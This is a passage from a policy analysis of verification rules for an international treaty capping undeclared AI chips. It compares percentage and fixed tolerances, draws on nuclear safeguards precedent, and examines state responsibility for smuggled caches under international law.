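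| State | Stock (H100-equivalents) | 1% of the stock | Time for that 1% to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 million | 144,000 | 41 days |
| A state with 10 million | 10 million | 100,000 | 58 days |
| China | 2 million | 20,000 | 10 months |
| The imaginary state | 1 million | 10,000 | 19 months |
| A state with 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 160 years |

If an agency's estimates are accurate to within 1% nine times out of ten, the third column also gives its margin of error. For the state with 10 million chips, the margin is more than six times a ceiling of 16,000, and the agency would wrongly find an honest government over the ceiling about 40% of the time. For the state with 10,000 chips, the margin is only 100, but the ceiling is useless because the government could leave all 10,000 undeclared and hide another 6,000 for an ally without exceeding it.

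A tolerance of 1% would solve both problems, holding the small state to 100 chips and keeping false alarms in the large one to about one in 20. But it would let the United States have 144,000 unaccounted chips, enough to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in six weeks. The two rules set the same allowance for a stock of 1.6 million chips, a little below China's.

A percentage allowance also grows quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the American stock grew at that rate, the 1% allowance would rise from 144,000 to 360,000 in a year. The safe ceiling would fall from 16,000 to about 5,300 in that year if training methods improved threefold. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs, and 1% of that already exceeds the 16,000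 ceiling.

Negotiators would also have to decide which chips count towards a state's stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that owns them, but large American companies often build data centres abroad. Chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia would raise the United States' allowance under an ownership rule and Malaysia's under a location rule. Location fits a national chip balance better because customs records show where chips go.

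### Whether the error has to grow with the stock

A percentage allowance makes sense if errors grow as fast as the stock, but whether they do depends on the kind of error. Suppose a country has ten million chips in 1.25 million eight-chip servers. Suppose also that clerks record 1% of the servers wrongly, and that each mistake is equally likely to add a server or leave one out. Most mistakes would cancel out, and the total would be within about 1,500 chips of the true number nine times out of ten.

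Errors that affect a whole category of chips don't cancel out. The error in the *Changelog* is an example. Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's NVIDIA chips from the figure for smaller owners, which inflated the world total by more than 60 times a ceiling of 16,000. Once its analysts noticed the error, they could correct all of it at once. An agency could likewise look for and remove shared errors in a large state's records, which would leave the state with a much weaker claim to a larger allowance.

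Unrecorded scrap is harder to eliminate. If owners threw away one chip in a thousand without a certificate, the United States would have 14,400 missing chips, nearly enough to reach a fixed ceiling, while a state with 10,000 chips would have ten.

### Measurement error at Rokkasho

The IAEA has the same difficulty at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. The significant quantity is 8 kg whatever the plant's size, but the measurement error grows with the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant.

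Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, discusses the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan, which was then going through its startup tests. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and is critical of the safeguards. Rokkasho's designers planned for it to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The significant quantity is about 0.1% of the plutonium in that fuel, while the usual measurement error is about 1%. The IAEA formerly calculated the smallest loss that its accounts could reliably reveal as follows:

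**detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × plutonium processed between inventories**

The factor of 3.29 limits false alarms to 5% and gives a 95% chance of detecting a real loss. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula to Rokkasho in 1990. For about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year and one inventory a year, it gives:

3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 ≈ 246 kg

This is more than 30 significant quantities. Under the same two requirements, in the state with 10 million chips, the agency could raise an alarm only if its estimate exceeded 100,000 missing chips, to keep false alarms to 5%. The true number would have to be about 200,000 for the estimate to exceed that threshold 95% of the time.

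For a time, the IAEA used a relaxed goal based on this formula, which was in effect a proportional tolerance. It had apparently dropped the relaxed goal by 1991. Some people saw this as a move to stricter standards, but Lyman thinks it may also have been a way to hide how little the accounts could detect. The fixed goal of 8 kg remained, although accounting alone could not meet it at a plant of this size.

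### Extra surveillance instead of a looser limit

At Rokkasho, the IAEA and Japan tried to make up for weak accounts with more monitoring. They began discussing it in 1988, and a multinational forum spent four years developing recommendations, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. They studied a way for inspectors to use the operator's instruments by copying the signal and checking that the copy is authentic. Since 2005, the IAEA and Japan have jointly run a safeguards laboratory at the plant, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. The Japanese government also cites surveillance and seals when answering critics such as the campaign group CNIC, as CNIC's *Data* reports.

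Another remedy is to balance the accounts more often, so that less plutonium passes through between inventories. With weekly balances, the formula gives 246 ÷ 52, or about 4.7 kg, which is below the significant quantity. But a full inventory takes about a week, so inspectors would have to measure the plutonium while it was still moving through the plant. Frequent balances also don't rule out small, repeated thefts, such as 4 kg a week, which would add up to 208 kg in a year.

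Near-real-time accounting can be slow to reveal a large loss, as it was at Britain's Thorp plant. In 2001, officials from the plant's operator, BNFL, and from Euratom, the European inspectorate, described the plant's system as fully operational. A pipe later began to leak, and about 190 kg of plutonium escaped into the building. The accounts gave the first sign of trouble, but only after eight months.

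A small gap in the accounts doesn't prove that little is missing. The 2007 balance for Rokkasho published by CNIC lists 1,880 kg of separated plutonium and apparently only 1.3 kg unaccounted for. But with an error of 1% and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss would be 62 kg.

Lyman has no confidence that the extra measures meet the 8 kg goal. He objects that sharing a laboratory with the operator creates a risk of tampering. He also cites members of the team that designed the safeguards, who said the most important factor in the safeguards' success was full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. A government hiding plutonium would not cooperate fully, and neither would one hiding chips, although chip inspectors would at least have serial numbers to check.

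### Battleships and refrigerants

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set different limits for different countries, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of the American figure and got 60%. Many of its officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A chip agreement that formally gave China a seventh of the American allowance, in proportion to the two countries' stocks, could cause similar resentment.

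The naval treaty also contained something like a per-site threshold. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could have, so the powers competed to build ships just under the limit. The main naval powers did not agree on cruiser totals until 1930.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kg of the main listed chemicals per person each year. This per-person limit left poorer countries room to catch up. A chip allowance based on population, at one undeclared chip per 100,000 people, would give the United States about 3,400 chips and China and India about 14,000 each. Neither the danger of hidden chips nor the error in counting them depends on population, though some governments might find such an allowance fair.

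### American limits on other countries' chips

The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) issued and the government abandoned before enforcing, gave most countries the same basic allocation of about 50,000 high-end GPUs. India had the same allocation as Malta, despite having more than 2,000 times as many people. The United States and 18 allies had no cap, and buyers there faced fewer formalities. Exporters had to file a buyer's certificate only when the buyer's chips reached a combined performance score of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s. Elsewhere, the limit for small orders without a licence was 1,700 H100s.

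Most objections concerned the ranking of countries. The European Commission complained because the rule capped some EU members, such as Poland, but not others, such as Germany. The Commerce Department itself later argued that placing dozens of countries in a second tier would have harmed relations with them.

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed that the Commerce Department hold China's total computing power to 10% of the American total, counting both the chips China makes and those it buys. He warned that without this cap, limits on individual chips could lead to "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

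In January 2026 the department adopted a different ratio, which would let companies sell China up to half as many chips of certain models as they had sold for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA had sold 2 million H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory, and that 85% had gone to American customers. China could therefore buy 850,000 H200s, or about 890,000 H200-equivalents including a similar AMD chip. If the administration approved every model the rule covers, the total would rise to 2.3 million.

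The two ratios are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI estimates, in figures given in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. With the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in, the total is 1.82 million. Another 890,000 would raise it to 2.7 million, or 19% of the American stock in the table, which is almost twice Moolenaar's limit.

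CNAS doubts that officials could enforce the conditions on these sales, because a buyer in China could pass the chips to someone else or rent them out remotely. The administration can also raise the cap whenever it likes. China's own policy may matter more than the cap. According to IFP, an American think tank, NVIDIA had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly paused production to wait for import approvals from Beijing. Later that month, NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had the approvals and would restart production.

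### Declared stocks and hidden stocks

All these limits apply to what countries openly own, use or buy. The naval treaty let Britain have five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's, but did not let either country hide any. A bigger economy or more people to serve can justify a larger declared stock, but not a larger hidden one. A chip agreement could accept 14.4 million declared chips in the United States and 2 million in China and still apply the same tolerance of 16,000 unaccounted-for chips to each.

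Hidden chips can nevertheless put a country over a limit on its total stock. Moolenaar's 10% limit would be 1.44 million chips, based on the American figure in the table. China has 1.16 million chips excluding smuggled ones, which is below the limit. Adding the central estimate for smuggled chips puts China 380,000 over, and adding the low estimate of 290,000 puts it at about the limit. Moolenaar did not specify whether smuggled chips would count. A limit based on the ratio between declared stocks therefore needs a separate rule for undeclared chips.

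### A fixed ceiling with more checks in large states

One compromise follows the approach at Rokkasho, with the same limit everywhere and more inspection where there is more to inspect. Suppose 16,000 of the chips in a state's delivery records are missing. Inspectors pick chips at random from the records and ask to see them. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip, they need about:

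**number of checks = 3 × stock ÷ 16,000**

This is about 190 checks in the imaginary state, 380 in China and 2,700 in the United States. The United States would face seven times as many checks as China, but 2,700 is a small burden for a country with 14.4 million chips.

The sample has to come from complete records, because inspectors can't ask for a chip that isn't in the records. A missing chip could also be ordinary scrap. If one American chip in a thousand had been scrapped, inspectors would expect to find two or three missing in such a sample even if the government had hidden none. They would have to trace each one and subtract confirmed scrap from the total before comparing it with the ceiling.

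### A proportional trigger for questions

Negotiators could instead combine a percentage with a fixed number. The agency would question a government when the estimate of its undeclared chips passed 1% of its stock, but would find a breach only if it could prove that more than 16,000 were hidden. This works for the imaginary state, where questions would start at 10,000 chips, but in the United States they would start at 144,000, nine times the limit for a breach. With the same 1% error, a US government that hid 100,000 chips would avoid questions about seven times out of ten.

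The trigger should therefore be 1% of the stock or 16,000 chips, whichever is lower.

| State | Margin of error | Questions start above | Chance that an honest state faces questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 144,000 | 16,000 | 43% |
| China | 20,000 | 16,000 | 9% |
| The imaginary state | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| A state with 10,000 chips | 100 | 100 | 5% |

Small states could no longer hide their whole stock without attracting attention, but the United States would face questions after almost half of the agency's estimates. Lyman argues that inspectors of plutonium should accept more false alarms, much as travellers have accepted stricter airport security since 2001. The comparison is reasonable for chips if answering a question takes a government only some paperwork.

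Questions would also need deadlines. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. The operator believed it was stuck inside the equipment, but refused the IAEA's request to cut the equipment open and measure the plutonium. The operator agreed only after an American campaign group made the gap public. It then took more than two years and $100 million to reduce the gap to less than 10 kg.

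A large state could reduce the number of questions by improving its records. To face false alarms as rarely as the imaginary state, the United States would have to cut its margin of error from 144,000 chips to 16,000, or 0.11% of its stock. Under a purely proportional tolerance, its government would have little reason to do so.

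## Who answers for chips in private or criminal hands?

A national ceiling covers every undeclared chip in a country, whoever hid it. Suppose a state has 14,000 undeclared chips, below its ceiling of 16,000, and a smuggling ring brings in another 4,000. The state is now 2,000 over, even if no official knew about the ring. Negotiators have to decide whether this counts as a breach by the government. Under general international law it often would not, but the parties to a treaty can agree on a stricter rule.

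### When a private act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (text from the Centre for International Law, 2001). Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it, including a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat several of them as customary law. Where a treaty has its own rules, those apply instead.

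A state answers for all its organs, from ministries to local authorities, even when officials exceed their powers or disobey instructions. If a procurement officer in the defence ministry used the position to hide 500 chips against orders, the state would still be responsible.

A state answers for what private people do only in a few cases, mainly if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own. According to *State responsibility*, the Commission's commentary on the articles, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation. The commentary relies on a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over US support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for its own support. But heavy subsidies, and even general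 control over the rebels, were not enough to make it responsible for everything they did. To hold it responsible for the rebels' abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

By this standard, a ministry that lends money to a chip dealer does not automatically answer for the dealer's hidden chips. Inspectors would need evidence about the cache itself, such as an official's order to set it up or government engineers running its machines. A government that discovered a smuggler's cache and decided to keep it running would probably have adopted it.

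The articles also cover breaches that consist of many small acts. If a treaty defines a series of acts as wrongful in aggregate, the breach occurs with the act that completes the series, but it then extends back to the first act. For example, if a ministry set up caches of 16 chips one at a time, the 1,001st cache would put it over a ceiling of 16,000 chips. If the treaty defined the breach this way, the state would have been in violation since the first cache.

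### The duty to prevent

A state can also break its own duty by failing to stop private people. *State responsibility* explains that a state may be responsible for the effects of their conduct if it did not take the necessary measures to prevent them. It is hard to prove what the government knew and what it could have done.

In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and nobody could prove who had laid them. Britain argued that Yugoslavia had done it with Albania's help, but in the *Corfu Channel case* (1949) the ICJ rejected that claim because such a grave charge needed more certainty. The court also held that the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof, according to the ICJ summary. But it accepted indirect evidence, because a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for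 outsiders. Albania had been watching the strait closely, so the court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania knowing and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

A journal commentary, also called *Corfu Channel Case*, considers the alternative of presuming that a state knows what happens on its territory. Albania would then have had to prove that it was not negligent. The court refused to adopt this presumption. A national ceiling that ignored fault would be stricter still, because a government would be responsible even if it proved that it knew nothing.

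Indirect evidence would work well for a hall of 16,000 chips, since somebody has to approve its 16-megawatt power connection, but it would be much weaker for two servers in a hospital basement.

The ICJ considered the duty to prevent again in 2007, in a case that Bosnia and Herzegovina had brought over alleged genocide across the country during the Bosnian war. The court found that genocide had taken place only in the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995. It found no evidence linking Serbia to that genocide as a perpetrator or accomplice, according to Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes*. The ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007) nevertheless announced that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent it. A state does not have to succeed in preventing genocide, but it must use all the means reasonably available to it. It is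 responsible if it manifestly fails to take measures that were within its power and might have helped. The court awarded Bosnia no compensation because nobody had shown that Serbian action would have averted the massacre.

The word "manifestly" sets a high standard for accusing a government over hidden chips. A police force that searched for them but missed a hundred caches would probably not have failed manifestly, but a customs service that ignored ten tip-offs about the same warehouse might have.

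### What "ensures" requires

Under Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each party "ensures" that all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents are in declared facilities. Judges have interpreted this verb in a treaty on deep-sea mining, which requires each company to have a sponsoring state and that state to ensure that the company obeys the rules. The leading opinion is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

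The chamber decided that a sponsoring state must "exercise best possible efforts" to control the company's behaviour, but does not have to guarantee it. This means passing suitable laws and enforcing them with some vigilance. The state has to do more when the activity is riskier, and measures that are adequate today may become inadequate as technology improves. It also has to act on plausible signs of danger before the scientific evidence is complete. The state is liable for damage the company causes only if the state's own failure contributed to it, and the claimant has to prove that link.

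If a court read Article V in the same way, an undeclared cluster of 20 H100s would not by itself put a state in breach. The state would be in breach if it had never required owners to report such clusters, or had ignored evidence of one. Once cheap location checks for chips became available, a state that refused to use them might also be failing in its duty.

But a court might read the draft more strictly. The mining treaty expressly protects states that have taken appropriate measures, and the draft's Article V has no such clause. Article I also requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders, which sounds more like a promise of a result. The parties should put in writing whether they are promising a result or only appropriate measures, because this could decide whether a smuggler's cluster counts as a violation by the state.

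For holdings below the limit, the draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice new clusters. This is a weaker standard than best possible efforts, and it covers the small holdings from which somebody could build up a thousand caches. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that could make the phrase more specific. Governments could compare chip imports with the needs of known facilities, require banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, and pay insiders for verified information. The paper proposes these methods mainly for detecting violations by other states, but a government could also use them at home. It warns that buyers could evade financial checks with shell companies and customs checks with older chips. A government that used all these methods and still missed some caches would have a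 good case that its efforts were reasonable.

### Three older rules on private actors

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do, and to apply the same law to its citizens abroad. Under a chip treaty with such a clause, a state could prosecute one of its citizens for running a hidden cluster in another country. The same criminal code could also ban splitting holdings.

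UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It requires all states to ban these groups from acquiring such weapons, to secure and account for related materials, and to enforce border and export controls. It binds even states that have joined none of the weapons treaties. A similar resolution on chips could bind smuggling hubs that stayed outside an agreement, but the United States and China could each veto it.

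Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter. States bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continuously supervise. Many lawyers conclude that a breach by a private space company is a breach by its state. Governments can accept this because launches are conspicuous and can be licensed one by one. Governments could license and supervise large data centres in the same way, but not caches of chips they don't know about.

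| Rule | What the state must do | Is the state in breach if someone breaks the rule despite diligent enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Make violations a crime, including for citizens abroad | Probably not |
| Resolution 1540 | Pass and enforce laws, secure materials, control borders | Probably not |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Authorise and supervise private activity, and answer for it | Probably |
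| Draft agreement, clusters above 16 | "Ensures" that they are in declared facilities | Not on the mining chamber's reading, but the text is unclear |
| Draft agreement, smaller holdings | "Reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and aggregation | No |

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state nuclear research institute had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10% on average and 77% at most. It also emerged that scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. The government had recently accepted the additional protocol, which widened its reporting duties. It said a small group of scientists had carried out the laser experiments without its knowledge or approval.

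That November, the IAEA's Board of Governors judged the failure to report the experiments a serious concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the work had continued. It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and did not refer the case to the Security Council.

South Korea itself had a duty to declare its nuclear material, so the Board did not have to decide whether the scientists had acted alone. A chip treaty could similarly require a government to register every cache it knew of or should have known of. Inspectors would then not need to prove who had ordered the chips hidden.

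The case is less helpful as a guide to penalties. The plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. If the dangerous quantity of chips were 3,200, the same share would be about a quarter of one chip. South Korea also disclosed its work late, four years after the laser experiments and 22 years after the plutonium work. It had no written guarantee of lenient treatment. A government that found 4,000 smuggled chips would have much more to fear from reporting them, so a treaty should specify the consequences in advance.

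### Chips in one country, owners and users in others

Suppose a company in state B legally buys 4,000 H100s there and smuggles them into state A, where they run in rented buildings. Engineers in state C operate them over the internet. Each of the three states already has 14,000 undeclared chips and a ceiling of 16,000, so any state that has to count all the smuggled chips goes 2,000 over. The table shows which state would exceed its ceiling under different rules.

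| Chips count towards the state where... | State over its ceiling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the chips are | A | A may know nothing about them |
| the last official record puts them | B | The chips have left, and A's records look complete |
| the owner is based | B | B cannot search buildings in A |
| the users are | C | The count moves whenever the users do |
| any of these applies | A, B and C | The three totals add up to 54,000, but only 46,000 chips exist |

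Dividing the chips equally among the states would be worse. Each state would add 1,333 chips to its count and reach 15,333, so none would exceed its ceiling, even though the 4,000 chips could still work together.

Location is the best basis for the count because A's police can enter the buildings and seize the chips. A national chip balance would at first assign them to B, where the records show a delivery and no export. When somebody finds the chips, the agency has to add 4,000 to B's exports and 4,000 to A's imports. If A declared them without the import correction, its declared stock would rise with no matching import, and its estimated number of undeclared chips would fall by 4,000. A dishonest government could smuggle chips in, pretend to discover them, and use the lower estimate to hide 4,000 others.

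B and C should still have their own duties. B can investigate the company and improve its export controls, and C can prohibit its residents from operating undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues take this approach in their restrictions on research. For example, if a company in one country hires a worker in a second to operate chips in a third, they make each government responsible for stopping the part within its reach. The deep-sea mining rules also allow overlapping duties. A company that has the nationality of one state but is controlled by another may need both states as sponsors, and ITLOS held that each sponsor can be liable for the full damage.

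Counting by location needs two exceptions. If B's government directed the smuggling, the chips should count towards B's ceiling; otherwise B could keep its whole secret stock abroad. If A has not joined the agreement and so has no ceiling, the chips should count towards the owner's state. The draft would let non-members rent computing time on chips in member states because inspectors would monitor those chips, but they would not be monitoring a hidden cache.

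### Hiding behind smugglers

The case for counting criminals' chips is that a government could otherwise claim that its own chips belong to criminals. Suppose a state has a ceiling of 16,000 undeclared chips and inspectors have evidence of 20,000. A ministry secretly controls 10,000 of them, and smugglers own the rest. If only the ministry's chips count, the state is under its ceiling even after inspectors prove who controls each cache. The state is 4,000 over if every chip counts, and inspectors don't need to establish who owns which chips. Another reason to count the smugglers' chips is that the government could seize and use them.

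Strict liability, which holds a state responsible whether or not it was at fault, would sometimes be very unfair. A foreign gang could push a poor state with a small customs service over its ceiling, and a rival state could do the same deliberately. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, smuggling in 2,000 chips would cost about $62 million, which is cheap for a government that wants to put its rival in breach. The accused state might have no legal excuse. The Commission's articles excuse a breach caused by events beyond a state's control, but not if the state had accepted the risk of those events, as it arguably would by agreeing to a ceiling without a fault requirement.

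A lower standard for poor states would give chip smugglers a reason to choose those states. In the mining case, ITLOS warned that companies would register in sponsoring states "of convenience" to escape strict controls. It would be better to help weaker states with inspections than to allow them a higher ceiling on unaccounted chips.

The mining opinion also mentions a compromise used in treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution, which impose liability without fault but limit its amount. A chip treaty could likewise count every chip in a state's territory but allow the harsher responses only when fault is proven.

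| What the evidence shows | Do the chips count? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The government found and promptly reported them | No | Seal the chips and trace the supplier |
| Inspectors found them, with no sign that officials knew | Yes | Questions and extra inspections |
| Officials ignored clear warnings | Yes | Deadlines for reform, then sanctions |
| The government ordered or controlled the cache | Yes, even if it is abroad | Sanctions and surrender of other chips |

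The draft by Scher and colleagues does not tie the response to a violation to who was at fault. Once its Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Governments may take these actions against a private group as well as a state. The draft also presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the draft's limits is trying to build superintelligence. A smuggler's training run could therefore lead to an attack on the territory of a government that knew nothing about it. The draft does require credible evidence, proportionate action and a later review, but except in emergencies it should also give the government a chance to shut the run down first.

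### Excluding chips that a government reports

Under strict liability, a government that finds a smuggler's cache has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would help prove a breach. Excluding promptly reported chips from the count removes that reason and rewards governments that search. If a state has 18,000 undeclared chips and its police find and report 3,000, its total falls to 15,000, which puts it back under the ceiling.

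The exclusion needs a short deadline. Article IV of the draft requires governments to halt and report any training run they discover that exceeds its limits. The draft sets no separate deadline for reporting newly discovered chips and only requires governments to update their register of clusters every 90 days. A cache of 16,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 73 days, so an official who found such a cache just after an update could let the run finish before the next one. Five days would be more sensible, and is the time the draft gives governments to answer another party's concerns. The period should begin when any official learns of the chips, not when the news reaches a minister.

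A government might also claim to discover its own caches just before inspectors find them. Under the draft, it has 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site after the Executive Council calls for an inspection. To prevent such a claim during that time, the exclusion should end for a site as soon as the agency or another party asks about it. Caches that inspectors find themselves would still count.

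Some false reports would still succeed. A ministry could give up one cache, blame a smuggler and keep the others. But it would have to hand over the chips, and 3,000 H100s cost about $94 million at 2025 prices. As long as the agency seals or destroys them, the state has 3,000 fewer chips for a secret run, even if it lied about the smuggler. The exception is a cache that has already been used to train a model, because the government could hand over the chips and keep a copy of the model. Inspectors should therefore check the machines and their storage for signs of a completed run before excluding any chips.
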